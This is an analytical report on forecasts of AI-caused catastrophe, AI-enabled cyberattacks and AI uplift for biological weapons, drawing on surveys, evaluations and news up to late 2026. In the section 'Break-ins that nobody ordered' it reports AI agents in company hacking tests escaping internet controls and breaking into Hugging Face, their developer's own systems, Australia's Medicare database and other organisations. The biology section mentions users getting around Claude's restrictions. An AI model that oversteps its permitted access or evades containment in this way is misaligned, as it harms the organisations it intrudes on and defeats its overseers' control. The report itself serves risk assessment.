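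The difference can be large. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't, because people will disagree about what they have seen. The average share she should expect is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. That is also her best answer under the institute's scoring rule, which penalises the square of the error. If the penalty were the size of the error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case.

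By the same calculation in reverse, an answer of 23% from this expert would mean she gave rapid progress only about a 4% chance. But if she had misread the question, as at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to doing, it would mean she gave it a 23% chance. Nobody knows how many panelists misread the question, so we can't convert the panel's answer into a probability.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the white paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. Its researchers defended the design of the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. They said that asking about the group also separates a stubborn member's own view from his forecast of what others will think. They also argued that several pieces of evidence supported each of the white paper's five main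 findings, so the error did not greatly affect its results. titotal accepted much of this but recommended also asking people for their own beliefs. That seems right, because a forecast can be easy to score and still not answer the question readers care about.

The dispute over the chance of rapid progress changes the estimated risk of a catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of about two and a half. If all other outcomes count as slow progress, a 23% chance of rapid progress gives an overall risk of 0.23 × 1% + 0.77 × 0.08%, or 0.29%, and a 4% chance gives 0.12%. Both figures are probably too low, since the panel also had a moderate scenario, which presumably carries more risk than the slow one. But no weighting of the scenarios could bring the panel's estimate above 1%, let alone near 20%.

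Bouchard also objects that the slow scenario isn't slow. In that scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, with occasional help. The median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was mid-2032 for a reliable general household robot, though its definition was stricter in some ways. If Bouchard is right, the 0.08% estimate applies to a world with considerable progress, and the risk would be lower still if AI stalled.

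### How much the threshold explains

Estimates are lower when the threshold for harm is higher. On Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, the forecast was a 25% chance of an event with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, based on only 36 forecasters. For a version with the same deadline but a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion, the forecast was 75%, based on 135 forecasters. Both forecasts are from around the start of 2025 and cover only malfunctions, not deliberate misuse.

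A user of the prediction market Manifold set almost the same threshold as the Delphi study, a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The forum post *Probability of AI-caused disaster* records a 32% chance of such a disaster before 2030, counting deliberate misuse as well as accidents. The post also found that some of its collected estimates contradicted each other.

| Who made the forecast | Harm caused by AI | Deadline | Chance |
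|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, slow progress | Over 10% of humanity dead | 2030 | 0.08% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, rapid progress | Over 10% of humanity dead | 2030 | 1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, combined medians | One event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2031 | About 15% |
| Delphi experts, dangerous capabilities only | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm | 2030 | 21.5% |
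| Metaculus | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, malfunction only | Before 2032 | 25% |
| Manifold | 1 million deaths or $100 billion | Before 2030 | 32% |
| Metaculus | 100 deaths or $1 billion, malfunction only | Before 2032 | 75% |

The financial threshold probably affects most of these forecasts more than the death threshold does. A faulty software update could cause $100 billion in damage without killing anyone, and it is much easier to imagine than the death of a million people. An estimate for "a million deaths or $100 billion" may therefore mostly reflect the chance of $100 billion in damage.

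Saeri and colleagues cite the 25% on Metaculus as evidence that their experts roughly agree with forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. This evidence is weak because the Metaculus threshold for deaths is a thousandth of their own, and by the factor-of-ten standard even 2% and 20% would count as agreement.

Different harm thresholds can't fully explain the range, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts considered an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and their answers imply a chance of about 15% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone, though their threshold was a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or comparable intangible harm. The lower death threshold should have produced the higher estimate. The Delphi experts also counted intangible harm and losses that build up over five years, which could explain some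 of the difference. The survey dates don't explain it, because the panel with the lower estimate answered at least six months later, when AI was more capable.

### Averages, medians and the choice of experts

The two studies also summarised their answers differently, with Saeri and colleagues reporting means and the Forecasting Research Institute reporting medians. A few very high estimates can raise a mean a lot while barely affecting a median. If seven experts out of ten gave a 5% chance of catastrophe and the other three gave 60%, the median would be 5%, but the mean would be 21.5%, the same as the figure for dangerous capabilities.

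The Delphi experts' real answers may have been less divided than that, but the experts differed most on the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about dangers with no historical record, such as AI with dangerous capabilities, than about familiar ones such as cybercrime. They also had different priorities. Each of the 272 experts chose up to three risks that worried them most, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of the lists.

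The choice of participants may affect the estimates even more. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because comparing 24 technical risks takes knowledge that general forecasters lack, but they warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be unusually worried, and participants in this survey rated only the risks they had chosen to study. About 79% of participants came from Europe or North America.

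The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, published in 2023, supports the warning about specialists. Experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of global catastrophes and tried to change each other's minds. According to Saeri and colleagues, forecasts from this tournament and a related study ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, defined as at least about 800 million deaths. That is a 35-fold range for the same harm and deadline. The ninth-round estimate for slow progress, 0.08%, is within the range of these earlier forecasts, and the estimate for rapid progress, 1%, is above it.

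*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports an even wider gap among 22 people whom the Forecasting Research Institute already knew disagreed. The worried participants, all specialists, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Both groups answered the same question, so the difference of more than 160-fold came only from who was answering. A random sample would differ less, but recruiting a panel mainly from one of these groups largely determines its result.

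However, superforecasters gave the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage a higher chance by 2050 than the experts did, at 70% compared with 62%. This fits a disagreement about whether AI could cause an unprecedented disaster, not about how dangerous AI is in general. Someone can expect fatal accidents and costly cyberattacks and still doubt that AI could kill 800 million people.

Even a single expert's estimate is less certain than it looks. Murphy and colleagues found that, across all their questions, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

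### Why a rank is not a probability

In the World Economic Forum's survey for its *Global Risks Report 2026*, more than 1,300 experts rated the severity of global risks. Harm from AI ranked 30th over the next two years but fifth over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk between the two lists.

A rank shows only how a danger compares with others. AI could move up because people had become less worried about something else, or stay in 30th place while becoming much more dangerous, if wars and trade conflicts were worsening just as fast. The survey's severity scores are better evidence of an expected rise. Respondents scored each danger separately, and the score for AI increased more from the two-year outlook to the ten-year outlook than the scores for most other risks.

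AI's low rank over two years doesn't necessarily mean that respondents thought it was safe. The World Economic Forum suggests that they may have seen its harms as distant, or counted them under other headings. Misinformation came second on the same list and cyber insecurity sixth, and AI contributes to both. Respondents also chose the one risk most likely to set off a global crisis in 2026. AI came eighth, with 4% choosing it. That figure doesn't measure how likely respondents thought an AI crisis was. Someone who thought AI had a 30% chance of causing one would still have chosen war if war seemed more likely.

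The World Economic Forum asked respondents about risks in 2026, 2028 and 2036. AI's rise from 30th in the 2028 ranking to fifth in the 2036 ranking could reflect dangers they expected by 2031 or only later.

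## Cyberattacks and unauthorised actions by AI agents

Computer crime happens every day and leaves records, unlike a disaster that kills 800 million people. AI is also unusually good at hacking. So if more capable models quickly make the world more dangerous, the effect should appear in cyberattacks before almost anywhere else.

### How well AI can hack

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, gives frontier models hacking tasks and estimates the longest ones they can complete with an 80% success rate, a stricter threshold than METR's usual 50%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes.

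In November 2025, AISI estimated that this time horizon was doubling every eight months, which multiplies it by 2.8 in a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which multiplies it by almost six. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether their results are part of a new, faster trend or a single jump.

This evidence is weakest for long tasks. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the results don't show how much further its abilities extend. However, the growth rate changes little when any single model from before Mythos Preview is left out, with the doubling time staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

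These tasks test one skill at a time, but real attackers combine dozens of steps. AISI therefore built two "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. AISI estimates that one of them, which has 32 steps, would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished it in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. That version was also the first model to complete the second range, in 3 of 10 attempts.

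Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, the split would be at least as uneven as three and six about 37% of the time. The success on the second range makes it more likely that the later version was better.

The ranges don't measure how the models would do against a company that was defending itself, because the simulated networks are small, nobody is watching them, and the model starts with access to them. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each of the 32 steps, the attacker would have a 19% chance (0.95^32) of getting through them all undetected, and a 60% success rate would fall to about 12%. With a 10% chance of being stopped at each step, the success rate would fall to 2%, though a criminal with thousands of targets could still make money at that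 rate. AISI is adding active defences to its tests, but nobody yet knows which figure is closer to the truth.

OpenAI's ratings of its models' hacking abilities have also risen quickly. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities, "High" roughly means that a model removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, and "Critical" roughly means that it can attack many well-defended systems without human help. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High, which it did as a precaution. On 1 September, it gave GPT-6 Astra its first Critical rating. This rise in seven months doesn't show that harm grew as quickly, because a higher rating also brings stricter safeguards and tighter limits on who can use the model.

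### Break-ins that nobody ordered

OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards in the July hacking test that ended with a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. These actions went against the tasks' goals, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

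The known damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several login credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models, but on 16 July it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the incident had occurred during one of its own tests.

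OpenAI's missed warnings are more worrying than what its agents took. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the behaviour first appeared in May, and that OpenAI concluded the cause was as much a failure of alignment, meaning the models' goals, as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company failed to act on several warnings and that the agents had also entered other outside systems. METR and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, reviewed the agents' behaviour independently, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore can't confirm OpenAI's account of May and June.

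Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July, saying its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

An OpenAI agent also broke into the database of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, during an internal test. It accessed public and non-public files, according to HuffPost Greece's *Reuters* summary (2026), which describes this as the first known case of AI hacking a government network. Access to private health files is harmful even if nobody sells or publishes them.

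None of these break-ins is known to have caused deaths or large financial losses. They are still good evidence that more capable agents have new opportunities to do harm, because a weaker agent would have stayed inside the test. The break-ins happened while the companies were testing hacking skills, so they are poor evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary office work. Both companies paused some of their riskier work afterwards.

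### What attackers did with AI in autumn 2026

Criminals have used similar agents on purpose. Starting in late September, a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to target more than 1,200 websites and broke into those of more than 100 companies, HuffPost Greece reports. Snorre Fagerland, a security researcher who watched the campaign in real time, estimated that it cost about $5,000 in computing, or $50 per company. The tractor maker Deere found no sign that the hacker had reached sensitive information, and the appliance maker SharkNinja said the attack affected only a minor page of user instructions.

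The price of cyberattacks may matter more than the damage each one does, because cheaper attacks can put many more organisations at risk without any advance in technique. A company whose data would sell for $500 isn't worth attacking if the break-in takes $2,000 worth of a skilled person's time, but it is if the break-in costs $50.

In November, several governments reported attacks that used AI:

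- Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, including two on operators of critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).
- India's cyber emergency team warned of AI-assisted attacks that had led to unauthorised payments, as The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) describes.
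- The FBI warned about an AI hacking system called ARTEX, which had given attackers high-level access to company networks in under three hours. It also identified attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which hackers stole the information of about 67,000 customers, PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Firms Turn Down Work As Breeches Jump 100%* (2026) reports.

Kumari reports in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that Google also described the first attack system it had seen find and exploit software flaws without human intervention.

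These cases don't show how common such attacks are, and Switzerland's cyber agency, the NCSC, says the scale of autonomous attacks is unclear. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 27 published cases from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out at least part of the attack itself in 13 of the 2025 cases (16%) and 79 of the 2026 cases (45%). The list depends on what companies and journalists choose to publish, and only a fifth of its entries have two or more independent publishers. Growing interest in AI could explain much of the rise in the total. It less obviously explains the growing share of attacks that AI carried out itself, although autonomous attacks may be more likely to be reported because they are more newsworthy.

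Reuters asked 16 security, technology and insurance firms about October 2026. Most reported more break-ins, and many put the increase at 30–100% (The Business Times, *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*). The table gives some of their answers.

| Firm | What it counted | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Customers' calls for emergency help | Fivefold increase |
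| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | Three times October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than twice its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | 72% above October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | 60% above October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | 41% above October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | 27% above October 2025 |
| Sophos and Huntress | Incidents | Same as October 2025 |

Most of these firms sell protection against attacks, so they have a reason to exaggerate the threat. The flat figures from Sophos and Huntress are more credible because they don't help to sell anything. A firm that gains customers will also record more incidents even if crime stays level. Rapid7 saw more minor break-ins but no increase in severe ones. October was only one month, and it may have been unusual because researchers had used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and some European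 governments took sites offline as a result.

Even so, the events of October weaken an argument that sceptics made earlier in the year. Some of them point out in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its release didn't lead to a cyber catastrophe. But criminals may have needed several months to build such models into working tools, which would still be much faster than the years Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary firms to take.

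British figures suggest less of a rise. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recorded 1,831 reported attacks in the year to August 2026 and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028* (The IT Nerd, 2026). TechRound gives 204 nationally significant incidents for the previous annual review. If the NCSC counted them the same way both times, the number fell by 61%. But its head, Richard Horne, had described the total as "fairly steady" between the two reviews, so the definitions may differ. The newer count also ends before October.

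### Whether losses are rising faster

Money lost is a better measure of harm than the number of incidents, because one theft can cost more than a thousand minor break-ins. On 29 October, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The previous record was the $1.5 billion that North Korean hackers stole from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, according to *Cyber Heist* (Yaffe-Bellany and Volz). Binance said it had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion and promised to cover the losses.

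AI's part in this theft is hard to judge. The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026), published the next day, reported no evidence that the hackers had used AI. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) later reported that Binance's investigation had found they used the company's internal AI tool to take control of two engineers' computers. But they had already got into the company by tricking an employee with a fake job interview, after months of preparation. The FBI blames North Korea, which rejects the accusation.

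The Binance case shows that AI can make companies more vulnerable as well as help attackers. If a company gives an internal AI tool wide access to its systems, anyone who takes over an employee's computer may get that access too. The Binance hackers might, however, have reached the money without the AI tool.

The losses from cyber-enabled crime that US victims reported to the FBI doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. In the ninth round of its survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how these losses would grow. The table gives the median expert's forecasts, with growth rates calculated from $21 billion in 2025.

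| Year | Losses if AI progress is slow | Annual growth since the previous row | Losses if AI progress is rapid | Annual growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | 19% | $31 billion | 48% |
| 2028 | $35 billion | 18% | $50 billion | 27% |
| 2031 | $46 billion | 10% | $70 billion | 12% |

Over the six years from 2025, losses would grow by about 14% a year with slow progress and 22% with rapid progress. Both rates are lower than the 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. If losses kept growing at 27%, they would reach about $88 billion in 2031. Even with rapid progress, the experts gave only a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more.

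The panel expected AI to make cybercrime worse, but not sharply worse over the whole period. It forecast that losses would multiply by 1.8 from 2026 to 2031 if AI progress is slow and by 2.3 if it is rapid. If losses kept growing at the recent rate, they would multiply by 3.3, which is closer to a sharp rise than either forecast. The experts answered in May and June, before the autumn attacks, and their earlier forecasts of AI abilities had been cautious.

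The FBI's figures are an imperfect test for several reasons. They include only what victims report. If the share of victims who report rises from 10% today to 15% in 2031, recorded losses will rise by half even if crime does not increase. A few huge thefts can also distort the total. In one day, Binance lost an amount equal to 30% of the FBI's figure for 2025. The total also includes fraud, which may depend more on deceiving people than on hacking. The experts named faked voices and video, automated targeting and personalised messages as important causes of future losses, but AISI's tests measure none of these skills.

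The total can also hide a fast-growing part. Suppose AI was responsible for 5% of the $21 billion lost in 2025, and that these losses double every year while all others grow by 20%. Total losses would grow by 24% in 2026 and 26% in 2027, both slower than the recent average. By 2031 they would be growing by 52% a year and would reach $127 billion. The growth rate up to 2025 therefore can't rule out a sharp rise later. To detect one early, we would need separate figures for losses that AI caused, which means deciding whether a crime would have succeeded without it.

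AI's hacking time horizon has grown severalfold each year, while reported losses have grown by about a quarter. The two periods overlap only partly, but the gap suggests that finding a way in is not the only thing that limits criminals. The Business Times reports that one ransomware gang had so many victims in October that it told a company trying to pay to wait until it had "capacity". Criminals may need people for the later steps, like the programmers who produced far more code but only slightly more finished software. If AI takes over negotiation and money laundering too, losses could catch up quickly. In the Binance case, the analytics firm Chainalysis saw thousands of transactions in a short period, which suggests that the thieves had already automated some of the laundering.

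### Whether attackers or defenders gain first

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) describes a July 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts. They broadly agreed that AI hadn't yet changed the balance between attackers and defenders, because criminals were making plenty of money with older methods. Some expected defenders to repair flaws so quickly that criminals would turn to deceiving people instead. The NCSC, by contrast, thought it highly likely that the most important development up to 2027 would be AI that helps attackers find and exploit flaws.

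Events since then partly support both predictions. The Binance thieves began by deceiving people, while the agents that broke into more than 100 companies looked for flaws in their websites. But the hope that defenders would fix flaws faster than attackers could use them has not come true so far. A security specialist told The National that AI has made it cheap to find weaknesses, "while fixing them still runs at human speed".

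Security updates can even help attackers for a while, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the software to learn what was wrong, then attack customers who haven't installed the update. The system that Google found was designed to do this automatically. The NCSC fears a "patch wave", in which AI uncovers so many flaws that organisations can't keep up with the updates, according to ThaiCERT's *National Cyber Security Centre warns that AI is accelerating vulnerability discovery* (2026).

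Suppose a hospital's technicians can install 40 urgent software updates a month and usually receive 30. If AI doubles the number they receive to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a month and reaches 240 after a year. The hospital is then less safe than before, even though the software's makers have released all 240 updates.

Such a wave should eventually pass, because old programs contain a limited number of serious flaws. If defenders found and repaired most of them by 2029, the annual hazard could rise for a few years and then fall below its present level. New flaws could prevent this decline, since programmers now produce much more code with AI. So could the equipment that some organisations keep even though nobody makes updates for it any more. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports Horne as saying that AI has made it possible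 to exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale, rather than creating new ways to attack.

AI companies can give defenders a head start. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software when it announced Mythos Preview. But if openly available models catch up within months, defenders have only that long to find the flaws, write repairs and get customers to install them. AI is well suited to finding and repairing flaws, but installation often depends on people, such as a technician who can switch off a hospital's computers only at night.

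Skilled defenders already benefit from AI. Hugging Face detected and analysed its July intruder largely with its own AI. Other organisations face obstacles that better models won't remove. Participants at the Federation's meeting cited staff who receive too many security alerts, the cost of connecting new tools to old systems, and rules that require regulated firms to explain an AI system's decisions. Security companies and large technology firms are therefore likely to benefit first, and hospitals and small businesses last.

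For now, AI seems to be helping attackers break in faster and more often, but there is no clear rise in severe attacks. The NCSC thinks that could change. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that in June the NCSC said attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical infrastructure. In November, the NCSC called it "highly likely", which means a chance of roughly 80–90% on the UK government's scale, that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on such infrastructure by 2028. A brief attack on one airport's ticket machines might be enough to fulfil the November forecast, so the number of severe attacks, and how long hospitals and power companies take to recover from them, will be better measures of whether the danger is growing.

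## Biological and chemical weapons

No terrorist has caused an epidemic that killed 100,000 people. Biological weapons still feature in many warnings about AI's short-term risks because one successful attack could do more damage than thousands of ordinary crimes. The main forecasts of very large losses concern biology because an infectious disease can spread around the world, while a chemical weapon harms only the people exposed to it.

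An attacker would need at least four things: knowledge, hands-on laboratory skill, suitable materials and equipment, and the intent to kill many people. AI mainly supplies knowledge. It might also teach some of the skill, but it can't do the lab work for a beginner or give a peaceful biologist the intent to kill. Most people who already have the skill also have much of the knowledge, so the danger depends on whether AI can help people who have neither get most of the way to a working weapon.

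### What novices achieved in a laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on written questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested whether such knowledge helps people in practice. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience.

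The participants spent eight weeks on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. About half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results didn't know who was in which group.

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group. Two more completions would have put the AI group ahead, so the trial doesn't show that AI made people worse. Too few people finished for it to show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the much lower actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

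Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI made a person 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could also have made success less likely, but they put the chance of at least some benefit at 85.5%. They added this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. However, people with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

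Participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model. This makes sense for work that is easier to copy from a video than from written instructions. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI came to think it was less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. It also tested only beginners. AI might help trained biologists more, because they are more likely to notice a wrong answer and ask a useful follow-up question.

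### Whether newer models would help more

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported on the participants' conversations with them. The team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND, paid particular attention to a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer.

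Sixty people in the AI group reached this step, and the trial counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. The new analysis found that only 29 went on to use a plan that could have worked, and that the models often gave bad advice. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so lack of practical skill may have stopped fewer people than it first seemed. However, the people who avoided the bad advice may also have been better at laboratory work, in which case the others might have failed even with a good plan.

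Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found that recent progress was mostly on difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risk. Many of the easier test questions no longer distinguish between models.

Other SecureBio scientists doubt that inexperience is much protection. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. But basic skills can be hard to learn alone, and only 9 of the 153 people in the trial completed even the core tasks.

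AI helps much more with computer work than with laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared, so we don't know how much of that advantage now carries over to the lab.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before and after the trial's results were known. Beforehand, the median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, about five times the actual rate. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%. After learning the results, the forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated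 in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much bad advice the older models had given.

### What the AI companies have concluded

AI companies have acted as if their models could already help. In July 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rated the model "High" for biological and chemical risk, a rating for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this and was applying the rating as a precaution. It gave GPT-5 the same rating for the same reason. Participants in the laboratory trial could use GPT-5 only in the trial's last two weeks, so their results provide little evidence about that model.

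Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons risk. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known weapons capable of catastrophic damage and use them. CB-2 concerns new weapons. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It gave the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections, according to its *Transparency Hub*.

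The second threshold, CB-2, may be close. Anthropic decided in June that Claude Fable 5 had not reached it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

Outsiders check only part of this work. SecureBio tested the biological abilities of OpenAI's first High-rated model and tried to get around its safeguards, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry. METR tested Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic cites METR's results on AI research, not biology. The companies also set their own thresholds and decide when a model has reached them. They have a reason to rate a model too low, because a high rating means costly safeguards, and a reason to rate it too high, because a high rating makes the product look powerful.

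These ratings also don't measure how many people would misuse a model. In September, Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Some had found ways around its restrictions, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which summarises reporting by The Guardian. Legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics, so outsiders can't easily tell what the researchers intended.

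In the same article, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London says that AI can amplify scientists' existing expertise. Experts see organisations with laboratories and trained staff as a more immediate danger than amateurs. According to Enikos' *New York Times* summary, Drew Endy, a biologist at Stanford, thinks today's chatbots have changed the overall risk fairly little, but that models designed for biological research could change it more. In August, Stanford and the Arc Institute announced that such models had helped to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports.

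### How much experts think the risk could rise

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their estimates covered laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, according to how Parry and colleagues describe the definition in the institute's later survey.

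The table gives the median expert's estimates. The five-year figures assume that the annual chance stays constant. The last column is the annual chance multiplied by 100,000 deaths, roughly the minimum for an epidemic to count.

| Situation | Annual chance | Chance within five years | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 1.5% | 300 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 7.3% | 1,500 |
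| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% | 6.1% | 1,250 |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% | 2.0% | 400 |

A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% would be a sharp, fivefold increase. AI has already met the condition for it, which was to match the virologists. Most participants expected that to happen only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had done it by April 2025.

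In a later survey by Parry and colleagues, run after o3 had matched the virologists, the median estimate for a similar event was still 0.3%, so the risk isn't necessarily 1.5% now. The estimate fell to 0.2% after forecasters saw the results of the laboratory trial. The two surveys had different participants, but the first group probably assumed that an AI with such a high score would also be very useful in a laboratory. Experts have underestimated how much AI knows about biology, but they have also overestimated how much that knowledge helps a beginner.

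Newer models could still raise the estimate. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that a future trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without, the median forecast rose to 0.7%. The estimated risk only about doubled even though the success rate was five times higher with AI, presumably because materials and intent would still limit attackers. Forecasters disagreed widely, with the middle half of first-round answers ranging from 0.005% to 1%.

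The safeguards in the table are strict. AI companies would have to keep their most capable models closed and stop users from bypassing their restrictions, and major economies would have to require firms that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The United States imposed new rules on DNA orders this autumn, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. If open-weight models catch up with closed ones, protection will depend more on the DNA checks.

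### Why a small chance can outweigh frequent harm

In the table, the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% adds 1,200 expected deaths a year. It would take 24 AI-related accidents a year, each killing 50 people, to add as many. But even at 1.5% a year, a government that waited for a first attack before acting would probably see no cause for concern until it was too late.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses this reasoning to estimate the danger from individuals and very small groups. Its model combines how many people could make a dangerous virus, how many of them would try, how likely they are to get away with it, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people it would kill.

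Righetti then supposed that AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and could also help plan an attack. Without new safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the difference at about $100 billion a year. Eleven reviewers, six of them subject experts and five superforecasters, estimated a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and 8,000 expected deaths.

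The models in the laboratory trial probably didn't meet his condition. By a rough calculation from the two success rates, the largest plausible gain is about seven percentage points, below the ten he assumed. The comparison is loose because most of the participants were undergraduates with only eight weeks to learn, and the models have improved since.

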